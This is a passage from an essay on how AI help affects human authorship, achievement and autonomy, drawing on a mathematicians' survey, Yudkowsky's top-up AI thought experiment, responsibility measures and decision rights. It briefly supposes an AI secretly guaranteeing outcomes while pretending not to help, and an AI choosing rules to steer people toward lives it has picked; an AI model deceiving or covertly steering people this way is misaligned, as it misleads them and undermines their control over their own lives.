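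In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays, and the group without tools reported the most. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting their own essays accurately.

Both experiments were small, and the participants wrote what researchers asked them to write, which is rarely something a person has longed to write. A person can also feel like the author without being one. An assistant that tried to maximize felt ownership could write the song and then praise the woman's two changes until she believed those changes had made the song. Still, people sometimes judge their own part severely. Another mathematician in the survey had written up several proofs that an AI discovered, and thought the results were nice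 and useful on a CV, "but I am not proud of them".

### Do machines leave gaps where achievements used to be?

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation will create *achievement gaps*, parts of working life where people can no longer achieve what they used to. The gap is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job, but they are more interested in people who keep their jobs and now supervise machines, maintain them or follow their instructions. In their view, three of the four conditions for achievement then tend to be harder to meet. The person's own output is less valuable, she puts less into it, and the machine comes between her actions and the final product. They don't think automation does much to weaken the fourth condition, that the work is voluntary.

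They modelled the term on the *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and blame seems called for, but nobody can fairly be blamed. Daniel Tigard objected that the two cases don't match. If a machine has done the work, there is no human achievement to praise, so there is no need to find a person who deserves the praise. His point applies to a paper that one of the surveyed mathematicians had to read, which an AI had generated entirely and none of the human authors could explain clearly. A reader who learns this won't keep looking for someone to praise for the theorem.

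Tigard is right that the loss Danaher and Nyholm describe should not be called a gap in responsibility, but the person who would have done the work suffers that loss whatever it is called. As Scripter notes, Tigard himself accepts that automation may deprive people of opportunities to achieve things.

Scripter separates a weak thesis, that automation removes some achievements from work, from a strong one, that it leaves fewer overall. He accepts the weak thesis but argues that nobody has established the strong one, because automation can also create achievements. One way is *achievement spread*. An AI that diagnoses cancer takes a hard-won skill away from a few elite specialists, but it may let many ordinary doctors save patients they would have lost. The other is an *achievement swap*, in which automating one task frees people for another that is at least as worthwhile. An economist told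 Scripter that statistical software had replaced onerous calculation with conceptual work that was still difficult but enjoyable.

One could object that the doctors' success belongs to the software. Scripter grants that if a technology let anyone heal any illness with a touch, such healing would be no achievement. But he thinks medicine will stay far from this for some time, because doctors have to do much more than diagnose, and much of that work remains hard. His reply is fair as long as this remains true. A mathematician in the survey had made the kind of swap Scripter describes, spending less time on the details of arguments and more on the big picture, but expected AI to overtake people at the big picture too within a year or so.

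Scripter is right that the strong thesis needs evidence about how many achievements automation creates and destroys, which conceptual analysis can't supply. But a person's authorship goal can fail even if the total number of achievements rises. If a radiologist wanted to become a great diagnostician, she doesn't achieve that when a thousand rural doctors save more lives, or when she gets more time to comfort patients. She may come to like the new work better, as the economist did, and then she has lost little. Even the weak thesis is enough to cause a problem for an assistant that serves one person.

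Scripter also questions one of Danaher and Nyholm's main examples, the warehouse worker whose scanner dictates each step. He argues that choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement and that the work remains physically hard. He thinks the worker has mainly lost control over what he does, which Scripter calls an *autonomy gap*.

### Climbing when there is a helicopter

In all these cases the AI has done some of the person's work. Lee Sedol's complaint was different, because AlphaGo never played his moves for him. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

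Karlan thinks Sedol lost something, but not much, because being the best is worth little apart from the performances that earn the title. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one would be the greatest of all time, but nobody would care. A machine's superiority doesn't spoil the human contest either, just as a fighter jet's speed takes nothing away from Usain Bolt being the fastest human sprinter. Karlan is more worried about areas where AI displaces people altogether, especially in unequal societies, where people with fewer resources already find it harder to achieve great things.

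The jet is a convincing example partly because nobody needs Bolt to reach the other end of the track. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) explains what is special about such activities. Suits says that to play a game is to pursue a goal under rules that forbid the more efficient means, and to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A mountaineer turns down a helicopter ride to the summit for the same reason. Bradford notes that people also bake their own bread when they could easily buy better, and she takes such hobbies as a sign that people find difficult things worth doing for their own sake.

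Suits imagined a utopia in which people have everything they could need, including the answer to every scientific question. One man there builds houses because he likes building, although there are already plenty. Another works on scientific problems and refuses to look up the solutions, as one might with a crossword. Suits held that both men are playing games, and that games are all that would be left to do. But his main character, the Grasshopper, fears that most people wouldn't find life worth living unless they could believe they were doing something useful.

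The second man's position is close to that of a mathematician whose theorem an AI has already proved. She can still have the experience and accomplishment of proving it if she finds her own proof without reading the AI's, as students do with exercises. But if she wanted to discover something nobody knew, proving this theorem can no longer achieve that. Taking a helicopter to a summit doesn't change the climb for others in this way.

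Once the AI's proof is public, whether the mathematician still has reason to continue depends on how much of the authorship value came from being first. Suppose her numbers are the same as the novelist's: a result value v of 10, an authorship value a of 20, effort c of 5 and a chance of success p of 0.6. She now has the 10 whatever she does, so under the formula her own attempt is worth pa − c, which would be 7 if a were still 20. But if 15 of those 20 came from being first, only 5 are left, and the attempt is worth 0.6 × 5 − 5 = −2. If only 5 came from being first, 15 are left and the attempt is worth 4.

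A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem can still succeed when an AI could prove it but hasn't. However, she depends on everyone else's restraint as well as her own, unlike a climber, who only has to refuse the helicopter herself. Anyone with access to a strong enough model can prove the theorem first in an afternoon, possibly without knowing that she exists.

### Mathematics in 2026

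Computational Complexity (February 2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite safe". Hairer had not seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed but warned that this could change quickly, and compared AI at that point to an early-career graduate student.

In May, a language model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Ten more AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science followed in August. In September, an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

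Brandenberger and colleagues ran their survey between 17 September and 8 October, so almost all the answers came in before that last release. They recruited through colleagues, mailing lists and word of mouth, and received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85 per cent of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. They describe the result as an informal temperature check, and it can't show what mathematicians in general think. But they published a random half of the written comments, which show in unusual detail what people can lose when a machine becomes good at their work.

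One of these losses is a career. Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between 2,000 worth of AI usage for a professor and a postdoc at 40,000 a year. Another asked how hiring committees would recognize a talented candidate if an AI could replicate the candidate's papers. These worries are serious, but they are separate from authorship, because a guaranteed salary would remove many of them without making anyone the author of a theorem that somebody else had proved.

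Some respondents also minded losing the chance to be first. The one who asked about hiring committees thought it exciting that AI would teach people many new things, but was disappointed that there were "many problems I'll never have the chance to be the one to solve". Another had already avoided at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a problem that an AI might then solve at the first attempt. Several had become reluctant to talk about unfinished work. Some felt that even their old papers had lost value, or might soon, because an AI could now produce them. Karlan's argument about the sprinter applies to those papers, because the respondents proved the results when nobody else had, and that remains true even if an AI could prove them now.

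One group lost its chance to solve a problem itself because of something that may have been meant as help. The group had decided to work in the traditional way, using little AI and none for ideas. A visiting graduate student heard them present the work in progress, then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The respondent who told the story wasn't surprised that an AI could prove it, but was unnerved that the visitor had done this without warning. An assistant that knew only that the group wanted the problem solved would also have given them a proof.

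People can still understand a theorem that an AI has proved, and for some respondents that was enough. One had enjoyed proving new results but cared mainly about learning the answers, and wrote that "however I get to know is fine". An AI that explains a proof well gives this person nearly everything they want.

Others thought that the understanding they cared about came only from doing the work. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it and trust every plank without ever touching the valley walls or knowing why the bridge had to stand there. The respondent admitted that nobody ever re-derived every proof alone, but said that until now some person had usually worked through each one and could explain it to others. Another respondent sometimes asked AI to break down an argument instead of struggling with it, and found that each time made the next struggle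 harder.

This second group may be partly mistaken about what they need. A good teacher can lead a student through the dead ends as well as the solution, and an AI might learn to do the same. That would satisfy those who wanted only the intuition. But one respondent said that even after following every detail of an AI's proof, it was hard to feel that the insight was truly their own. Better explanations may not help this person, who wants to have found the insight, as the songwriter wants to have written the song.

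Many people have proposed that AI find mathematical proofs and humans explain them to one another, but explaining proofs is a different job for people who went into mathematics to prove things. Some respondents welcomed the prospect of better teaching and less pressure to publish. One expected the work to be unpleasant, and another doubted that anybody would pay for it on a large scale. Someone whom several professors had asked to check AI-generated proofs felt insulted at being turned from a collaborator into a "machine checker".

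### Purpose when AI does everything better

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that tasks don't become meaningless just because an AI could do them better. He observed that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much troubled by it. He enjoys trying to get better at a video game or cycle up a mountain faster. He thought that meaning comes mostly from other people, and that those who want accomplishment will still be able to spend years on a very hard project, much as researchers and company founders do now.

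He is surely right about cycling. Research is a harder case, and the survey suggests why. A mathematician never had to be the best in the world to prove something new, because better mathematicians were busy with other problems. An AI developer that can release 700 solutions in one day is not limited in the same way, so the comparison with more skilled humans no longer holds. People could still spend years on a hard proof, but more of them would be doing it as a game.

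Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which technology has made even many leisure activities unnecessary. If a person can become fit without exercise and learned without study, she loses one of her reasons for doing either. Bostrom thinks plenty would still be worth doing, including activities that people value for their own sake. He thinks people could also adopt goals to have something to strive for, which he calls artificial purposes. Other purposes he describes come from a person's ties to others, such as keeping up a tradition that requires people to take part themselves.

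The wedding song could have this last kind of purpose. If the sister wants a song that the woman wrote, even a better song by an AI wouldn't satisfy either of them. But the sister also has to believe that the woman wrote it, and good AI songs make that harder to believe. One young mathematician in the survey had tried AI and found it a complete waste of time and money, but still feared for their reputation because people now seem to assume that everyone uses it.

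## Help that guarantees the outcome

An AI can defeat an authorship goal by taking over part of the work or by getting to the result first, as described above. It can also defeat the goal when the person does nearly all the work herself, if it has guaranteed the result no matter what she does.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, imagines a very powerful AI that knows you and your surroundings so well that it can foresee you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn $999,750, as you would have anyway.

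It seems that you made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI supplied the rest. But if you had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole million. You would have ended up with the same amount, so it also seems that your work made no difference.

### Three ways to give someone money

Let e be what you earn. The AI in the example tops you up to its target, so you end up with max(e, 1,000,000), the larger of the two. Yudkowsky also considers an AI that gives you a million dollars however much you earn, which leaves you with e + 1,000,000. An AI could instead give you a smaller fixed amount, such as $250, which leaves you with e + 250.

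| You earn (e) | Top-up: max(e, 1,000,000) | Large gift: e + 1,000,000 | Small gift: e + 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,250 |
| 999,750 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,750 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,200,000 | 1,200,250 |

Below the target, the top-up works like a 100 per cent tax, because the AI gives you a dollar less for every dollar you earn. Under either fixed gift, you keep every dollar you earn. Earning $999,750 instead of nothing makes you $999,750 richer under both gifts but no richer under the top-up. The gift of a million dollars therefore leaves more up to you than the top-up of $250 does, although it is 4,000 times as large.

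Someone who earns $1,200,000 gets nothing from the top-up AI and may never hear of it. Yet she is only $200,000 better off than if she had earned nothing, because the AI would then have given her $1,000,000.

If you earn $999,750, the top-up and the small gift look the same, because the AI pays the same sum on the same day. They differ only in what the AI would have done if you had earned a different amount. The record of who did what is therefore identical in both cases, which is a problem for the assistance game, where such a record seemed enough to represent the wish to have written a book. A designer who wants the AI to distinguish the two has to make the reward depend on the AI's whole policy, including the gifts it would have made in other circumstances.

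### What would have happened if you had done nothing

Yudkowsky presents the dispute as a dialogue between two unnamed views. One could call them the *contribution view*, that you made nearly all the money, and the *steering view*, that your choices didn't determine where you ended up.

Defenders of the contribution view argue that the outcome depends on you, because the AI hands over $250 and leaves, and if you then didn't work, you would have only $250. Defenders of the steering view reply that an AI able to foresee your decisions would not have left only $250 if you weren't going to work.

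She compares this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Some people take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is in the closed one. Others take only the closed box, because people who do that get the million. The steering view's defender would take only the closed box, and she reasons about the AI's gift in the same way.

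Her complaint is that the AI looked over the possible outcomes and chose one before you had the chance, not that physics had already settled the future. Your decisions are part of physics, so a future that physics determines can still be one that you determine.

The contribution view and the steering view each describe a real dependence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened if one of several decision-makers had acted differently. You can work out what everybody will do, then change one person's action and leave the others as they were, or you can make the change first and let the others adapt to it. Leaving the AI's gift at $250 gives the contribution view's answer, while letting the AI adapt gives the steering view's. Which question is appropriate depends on whether the others can see the change before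 they choose (*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, 2024), and an AI that foresees whether you will work can see it.

One commenter on the essay preferred to ask what you would have earned without the AI. You would have earned $999,750, so by that measure the AI helped you by $250 and the contribution view is right. This is a good way to measure how much the AI helped, but it doesn't measure how much your work mattered once the AI was there, and under the top-up your work made no difference.

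The main objection to the steering view is that it is hard to see how anyone could help a person who holds it. Suppose an AI gives her a flat million so that she will end up with exactly $1,999,750, having foreseen that she will earn the rest. She objects to this gift, even though she welcomed the same sum from an AI that wasn't aiming at a total. So what she wants depends on the outcome, on what the AI does, and also on how the AI decided to do it. This also seems odd for someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because that is what works.

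Yudkowsky replies that people don't always care only about what works. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or the AI found the cure. But someone who wants to make a million dollars by her own efforts already cares about how it happens. If she also doesn't want an outside agent to steer her too closely, an AI that serves her has to respect that, even if her preference makes its task awkward. The steering view's defender says, "My utility function is not up for grabs." Yudkowsky adds that the algorithm also affects the outcome, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a million would have been very unlikely to pick $250.

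The reply is right about whose wishes count, but it leaves the AI with a strange instruction. Two commenters suggested a simpler one. The first proposed judging the AI by what it would have done if you had worked more or less hard, and the second proposed that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in your effort. An AI can check this without examining its own reasoning, because it only has to know its policy. The AI whose goal is for you to have exactly $1,999,750 fails because it would have given you more if you had been going to earn less. Two AIs that think differently but would give the same sums in the same circumstances get the same result on this test.

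It is normal to care about this. A girl who beats her father at chess doesn't want to hear that he would have let her win if she had played worse. Even if he played his best throughout and she beat him fairly, she wanted the result to depend on how she played.

### A backup that never acts

The father never had to throw the game, and the top-up AI never paid the woman who earned $1,200,000, so it is harder to say what their guarantees took away. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure that makes the question more exact. A person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters has degree 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins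 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. Someone who wasn't a cause of the outcome has degree 0.

Suppose the novelist finishes his book while an AI stands ready to write it if he fails. The book exists if either of them writes it, and the AI writes only if it is ready and he doesn't finish. Since he finishes, the AI writes nothing.

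We can hold fixed the fact that the AI wrote nothing. Then, if the novelist had not finished, there would be no book. No other change is needed to make the book depend on him, so k is 0 and his degree of responsibility is 1.

But a ready and reliable AI would not have sat idle while he failed. If we rule out that case as impossible, the book depends on him only if we also suppose that the AI wasn't ready. That is one change, so k is 1 and his degree of responsibility is 1/2.

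Both results agree with an example in Chockler and Halpern's paper. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy never misses, so his rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. The equations are the same as in the novelist's case, with Billy's throw as the AI's readiness and Billy's hit as the AI's writing. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if we may not. Halpern gets the same two numbers in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), using a later version of the theory in which the answer depends on which situations count as normal. He observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model to use.

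That is a fair description of Yudkowsky's dialogue. Holding the AI's inaction fixed is like holding its gift at $250, and letting its readiness matter is like asking what it would have given to an idler. Even so, the model closer to the steering view gives the novelist a degree of one half, while the steering view's defender says that her work changed nothing. The measure gives her more credit because it lets us imagine that there was no backup. The AI's degree is 0, like Billy's, because it did nothing that helped to produce the book, so it doesn't get the half that the novelist loses.

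The half does not measure the novelist's share of authorship. If nine reliable ghostwriters were standing by, the same model would give him a tenth, but he would still have written every page. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. In the $250 case, your work and the AI's gift each have degree 1 if the other is held fixed, since you would have fallen short of a million if either had been missing. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. They point out that engineers could use it to check whether a system will survive the failure of a part, because no part of a robust system has a high degree of responsibility. An assistant that makes a result equally robust has made the person easy to replace, and some people will mind that.

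There is some evidence that people judge one another roughly in this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple test of whether each member had made the difference at predicting how people assigned responsibility within a group. Halpern notes later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways someone's action could have become critical. But these participants were judging group members who had all taken part in a task, and they may feel differently about a helper who only watches.

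Philosophers have studied idle backups directly, though mostly to work out when people deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She steers to the right. Her instructor is happy with that and doesn't touch his controls, but he would have steered the car to the right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. It seems obvious that Sally steered the car, although it would have gone the same way without her. John Martin Fischer, who helped to develop examples of this kind, argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control. This suggests that the contribution and steering views are about different things, since you can be responsible for making nearly a million dollars without having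 controlled whether you would end up with a million.

Some critics reply that people like Sally do have an alternative, because they could have failed to do the thing on their own. Others think this alternative is too slight to matter for moral responsibility. For an authorship goal, though, this alternative matters most. If an AI is standing by to write the novelist's book if he doesn't, he can't prevent the book from existing, but whether he writes it himself is still entirely up to him.

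### Rescuing the novelist

If the assistant promises to write the book should he fail, he gets the result value either way. With the same numbers as before (v = 10, a = 20, c = 5 and p = 0.6), his attempt is then worth 10 + 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 17, provided the promise doesn't change the authorship value. That is more than the 13 he can expect if the assistant stands back, or the 10 he gets if it writes the book at once.

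If the guarantee halves the authorship value, the attempt is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 11, and he would be better off without it. The guarantee adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 by covering the case in which he fails, so it benefits him as long as it reduces the authorship value by less than 4/0.6, or about 6.7, which is a third of the original value.

A safety net matters more for the medical researcher, who values a cure at 100. With one, her unaided attempt is worth 100 + 12 − 5 = 107, compared with 100 if the assistant finds the cure straight away and 103 if it coaches her but never steps in. Patients no longer bear the risk that she will fail, but they still have to wait while she tries, and these figures leave out that delay. If many of them will die in the meantime, the assistant shouldn't wait.

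Long-distance swimmers have had to decide which safety measures undermine an achievement. Pathfinder International describes a woman preparing to swim the English Channel. Her crew may throw her food and drink from the pilot boat, but if she touches the boat, the swim is void. The Rottnest Channel Swim Association's *2026 Event Rules* (2026) forbid swimmers in its Australian race from holding on to a support boat or drafting behind one, unless they have an exemption. CLDSA, a South African association, requires a swim to be self-powered and safely supported, and lets the skipper call it off.

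The boat makes the swimmer much less likely to drown, but it doesn't make it any more certain that she will swim the Channel. If she gives up halfway, the crew could take her to France, but she wouldn't have swum there. Similarly, the novelist's rescue guarantees that there will be a book, but not that he will have written it. If all he wants is to have written the book, the promise of rescue doesn't diminish his success, and 17 is the right figure.

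The promise does lower the authorship value if he also wanted the book's existence to depend on him. Many people want something similar. A father who works to feed his children may want them to rely on him. If an AI would feed them anyway, he still pays for every meal, but they no longer rely on him in the way he wanted. For other people, the danger is part of the achievement. A climber whose rope never takes her weight has still climbed the cliff, but she hasn't achieved her goal if she wanted to climb it without a rope.

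The timing of a rescue can matter as much as the promise of one. A swimmer who grabs the boat has clearly stopped swimming, but a novelist who has written nothing for three months may have failed or may be thinking. An assistant that finishes the book in the second year could prevent him from finishing it himself in the fourth, so the novelist, not the assistant, should decide when he has given up. If a rescue would come slowly, the person's own effort can still affect how soon the goal is reached. In an example Halpern discusses, one doctor treats a patient on Monday, and another would have done so on Tuesday if the first had forgotten. The first doctor still makes a difference, because the patient is well a day earlier.

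### Hiding the guarantee

If a guarantee spoils things for the novelist, the assistant might try to hide it from him. Yudkowsky considers an AI that pretends it won't help but does when things go wrong. He remarks that this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two former heads of the US central bank, presumably because investors expected a rescue whatever the bank said. A superintelligent AI might be better at convincing people that it won't help.

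Even a perfect deception wouldn't give the person what she wants. As Yudkowsky puts it, "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". Under the top-up policy, your first million dollars of earnings add nothing whether or not you know about the AI. Hiding the AI changes only what you believe, which would be enough for the novelist only if all he wanted was to believe that the book depended on him.

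In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said that he did, because he was using "fun" to mean what makes a life worth living, and he thought it matters whether the person you love is real or a puppet. Ord thought this a strange use of the word. An assistant doesn't have to take sides in this dispute or the one over Nozick's machines.

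Secret help can also mislead people about their own abilities. If a woman's café is losing money and an AI secretly tops up its takings, she may conclude that the business is sound and borrow to open another. She would have been better off knowing about the losses.

An assistant can keep quiet about whether it would step in, without deceiving anyone, if the person asks it to. The novelist might say he doesn't want to know whether it would rescue him. He then knows there may be a safety net and can allow for it. But if he wants no safety net, the assistant has to be willing to let him fail.

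### When people stop trying

Another problem is that people may stop making an effort if they know the outcome is guaranteed. Yudkowsky gives the example of a child with a trust fund of a hundred million dollars, who could still do plenty but may not have strong enough reasons left to do it. He adds that not every child with too much help turns out this way, and that genes matter as well as circumstances.

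A sensible novelist might work less hard with a safety net, because finishing the book himself then adds less. Without one, each extra percentage point in his chance of finishing is worth 0.3 to him, since success brings him both the book and the authorship. With the safety net, it is worth 0.2, because he will have the book anyway, or only 0.1 if the guarantee also halves the value of authorship. Even at 0.2 a point, he would be worse off with the safety net if his chance of finishing fell from 0.6 to below 0.4, unless he had also saved himself some effort. Experiments would be needed to show how much people actually slacken when an AI guarantees the outcome.

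As the trust fund also shows, a person who already has a million dollars needs the next dollar less and may not bother to earn it. The large gift has this drawback even though it passes the commenters' test by leaving every dollar you earn counting in full. A gift of $250 passes the test too and leaves you with a reason to earn, but it doesn't help much.

It might be possible to change people so that they keep trying even when they know help will come. Yudkowsky prefers to look first for ways to change their surroundings, because changing people is riskier and should be done slowly.

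### Rules in place of rescues

Yudkowsky's own proposal comes from the law. He had long thought it foolish that courts follow precedent, because later judges know more than earlier ones. He changed his mind when he learned that the point of precedent is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan their lives knowing what the courts will do. Such a legal system gives people stable conditions in which to pursue their own goals, rather than trying to produce the best result in every case.

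Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful AI could help in the same way. It would give everyone a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, instead of watching over each person and stepping in. Because gravity always works the same way, for example, people don't pray for it to spare their aeroplanes. They learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. He presents this kind of help as a minimum that any alternative should match, not as the best possible.

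One commenter compared this to welfare payments. He would rather have a rule that gives an unemployed person a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide how much he deserves, or how much would encourage him to be idle. Another suggested an unconditional income for everybody, which works like the fixed gifts because people keep whatever else they earn.

A good rule must be stable, but it must also make the outcome depend on what people do. The top-up policy is stable and anyone can understand it, but people would see no point in earning less than a million. A good rule should probably also make exceptions for disasters, as the swimming rules do. One commenter pointed out that people can despair and may need to rest somewhere easier for a while.

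It may also be impossible to keep good rules simple. Yudkowsky concedes that existing legal systems do badly at this, because nobody can know all the regulations, let alone plan around them. One commenter feared that the rules people would really want, such as protection from injustice, are so complicated that applying them would take a mind, and probably an alien one. Yudkowsky replied that people only have to understand the rules, not the reasoning that produced them. People can predict a judge's decisions fairly well because they think in similar ways to the judge, even though a full description of the judge's thinking would be enormously complicated. This answer is reasonable if the AI can be held to rules that people can follow, but it doesn't show that such rules would cover everything people want protection from.

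The hardest problem is that an AI could foresee what people will do under each set of rules, then pick the rules that lead to the lives it has chosen for them. This would be a larger version of the flat million aimed at exactly $1,999,750. One commenter objected to this, wanting "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had devised. General rules reduce the danger because the AI can't easily tune a single rule to millions of different lives. The AI can also reduce it by committing to a rule in advance and keeping to it even when it foresees that someone will waste the opportunity.

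An assistant that serves one person can agree with that person on rules for how it will help, though it can't change the rules of the world. It might promise a novelist that it will comment on any chapter he sends, never write a sentence of the book, and leave the book unfinished if he does. He can then plan his work around the help he will get, and whether the novel is finished depends on him.

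## The value of making one's own decisions

Some goals that people want to achieve themselves take little work. The young woman who wanted to choose her own career might have done it in an afternoon, but her parents chose medicine for her first. She would have chosen medicine too. An AI that knew her well could also correctly predict where she would choose to live and whether she would choose to marry, but if it acted on those predictions, she would make none of these decisions herself.

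In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Raz thought this required suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food and feels no pain, but he can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or a little later. Although he makes these choices all day, he is hardly the author of his life. An assistant that settled every large question for the person it serves, and left him only trivial choices, would put him in a similar position, though a more comfortable one.

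Deciding differs from writing a novel in a way that changes the formula. The novelist gets the authorship value only if he finishes his book, but someone who wants to make a decision herself has done so once she decides, even if she decides badly. Let v₁ be the result value she can expect from her own choice, v₂ the result value she can expect from the assistant's, and c the effort of choosing. She does better to choose for herself when

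v₁ + a − c > v₂,

or in other words when a > (v₂ − v₁) + c. A more accurate assistant raises v₂, so she has to care more about choosing for it to be worth her while.

### Why people want to choose

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, gave several reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. The most obvious is that they tend to get what they like when they choose. A diner who orders from a menu will probably enjoy his dinner more than if the kitchen picked a dish at random. Scanlon calls this the *predictive* value of choice. This value is lower if the diner is drunk or wants to show off his French, and it depends on who else could choose. Scanlon might get a better meal in an exotic restaurant, for example, if his sophisticated friends ordered for him.

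Choice has *demonstrative* value when it shows something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present, although she would be more certain to like one she chose herself. If he chooses, the present reflects what he remembers about her, how much the occasion matters to him and how inventive he can be. He also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even though a talented graduate student might write them better. He feels this more strongly about his career and how to live.

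Its *symbolic* value comes from what other people would infer if he didn't have the choice. Where adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them implies that he isn't competent to make it. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, and eat worse, rather than admit in public how little he knows about food.

If an AI can accurately predict what a diner will enjoy, the diner's own choice loses most of its predictive value, because that value depends on how well the alternatives predict. The AI's accuracy doesn't reduce the demonstrative value of choosing. If an AI foresees which scarf Scanlon would have bought for his wife and orders it, she gets the same scarf, but he hasn't spent time choosing it or remembered anything about her. The effect on symbolic value depends on who else hands over the decision. If everybody in a restaurant lets an AI order,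 nobody looks ignorant. But if a family puts an AI in charge of their grandmother's bank account while they go on managing their own, she will probably see that they consider her less capable.

People sometimes want an outcome not to depend on their choice. Scanlon says he might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, so that nobody could take the result as his judgment of their merits or of what friendship requires. If so, an AI that made the decision for him would be helping him.

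### Which decisions an assistant may take

Amartya Sen's distinction between control and effective freedom helps show what an assistant can offer someone who doesn't make a decision herself. Alkire (2008) explains in *Concepts and Measures of Agency* that a person has *control* when she makes the choices and directs the procedures, whether or not she gets what she wants. She has *effective freedom*, or effective power, when others use their power in line with what she would have chosen, "and because of it".

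Keleher gives the example of relatives who carry out a dead man's will by burying him in the family plot because he wanted that, although he can no longer direct anybody. But if Bailey makes tiramisu because Bailey wrongly believes Alex would choose it over chocolate cake, Alex's effective freedom doesn't increase, even if Alex enjoys the tiramisu more than the cake. An assistant that gives people whatever they will enjoy most can likewise fail to increase their effective freedom.

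More control is not always better. Keleher can send a letter a long way without deciding whether a truck or a van collects it, which airport it passes through or what time it arrives. She doesn't want to decide these things, and she achieves more of her goals because the postal service decides them for her. Sen's explanation is that people who gain trivial options can lose the option of "a peaceful and unbothered life".

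On this view, an assistant may make the decisions its principal doesn't want to make, as long as it chooses what she would choose, and does so because she would choose it. The postal service leaves Keleher to decide what to write and to whom. The decisions people want to keep aren't always the important ones. A patient with a dangerous infection may care only that the antibiotic works and gladly let someone else pick it, while Scanlon wants to choose the forty-euro scarf himself. So the assistant has to find out what a choice means to the person as well as what depends on it.

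Effective freedom also can't replace control for someone whose goal is to decide for herself. If the young woman's parents chose medicine for her because they knew she would choose it, she had complete effective freedom but still didn't choose her career.

In her case there may not even have been a fact about what she would choose. She might have picked medicine after a week in a hospital and law after a long talk with her aunt. An assistant that chose for her would be deciding which of these people she became, with no hypothetical choice of hers to guide it. This problem rarely comes up with sending letters, since nearly everyone wants them to arrive soon and cheaply.

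Keleher describes a woman who has a nice house, plenty to eat and good clothes, but isn't allowed to decide how to dress or whom to invite for a meal. She may lose the house and everything in it when her husband dies. Someone who delegates decisions to an assistant is much better off than this woman only if they can take those decisions back whenever they like.

### What people pay to keep a decision

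A *decision right* is the authority to make a choice, as distinct from the outcome of that choice. Economists have measured what people will give up to keep a decision right, which comes close to measuring how much they value making their own decisions.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves. Participants first stated the least effort another player would have to make before they would hand over a decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over were equally attractive to them. Later they put a price on the gambles equivalent to those two options, this time with no decision to make or hand over. Most valued the gamble from handing over the decision more highly, so they had been willing to accept a worse gamble in order to decide for themselves.

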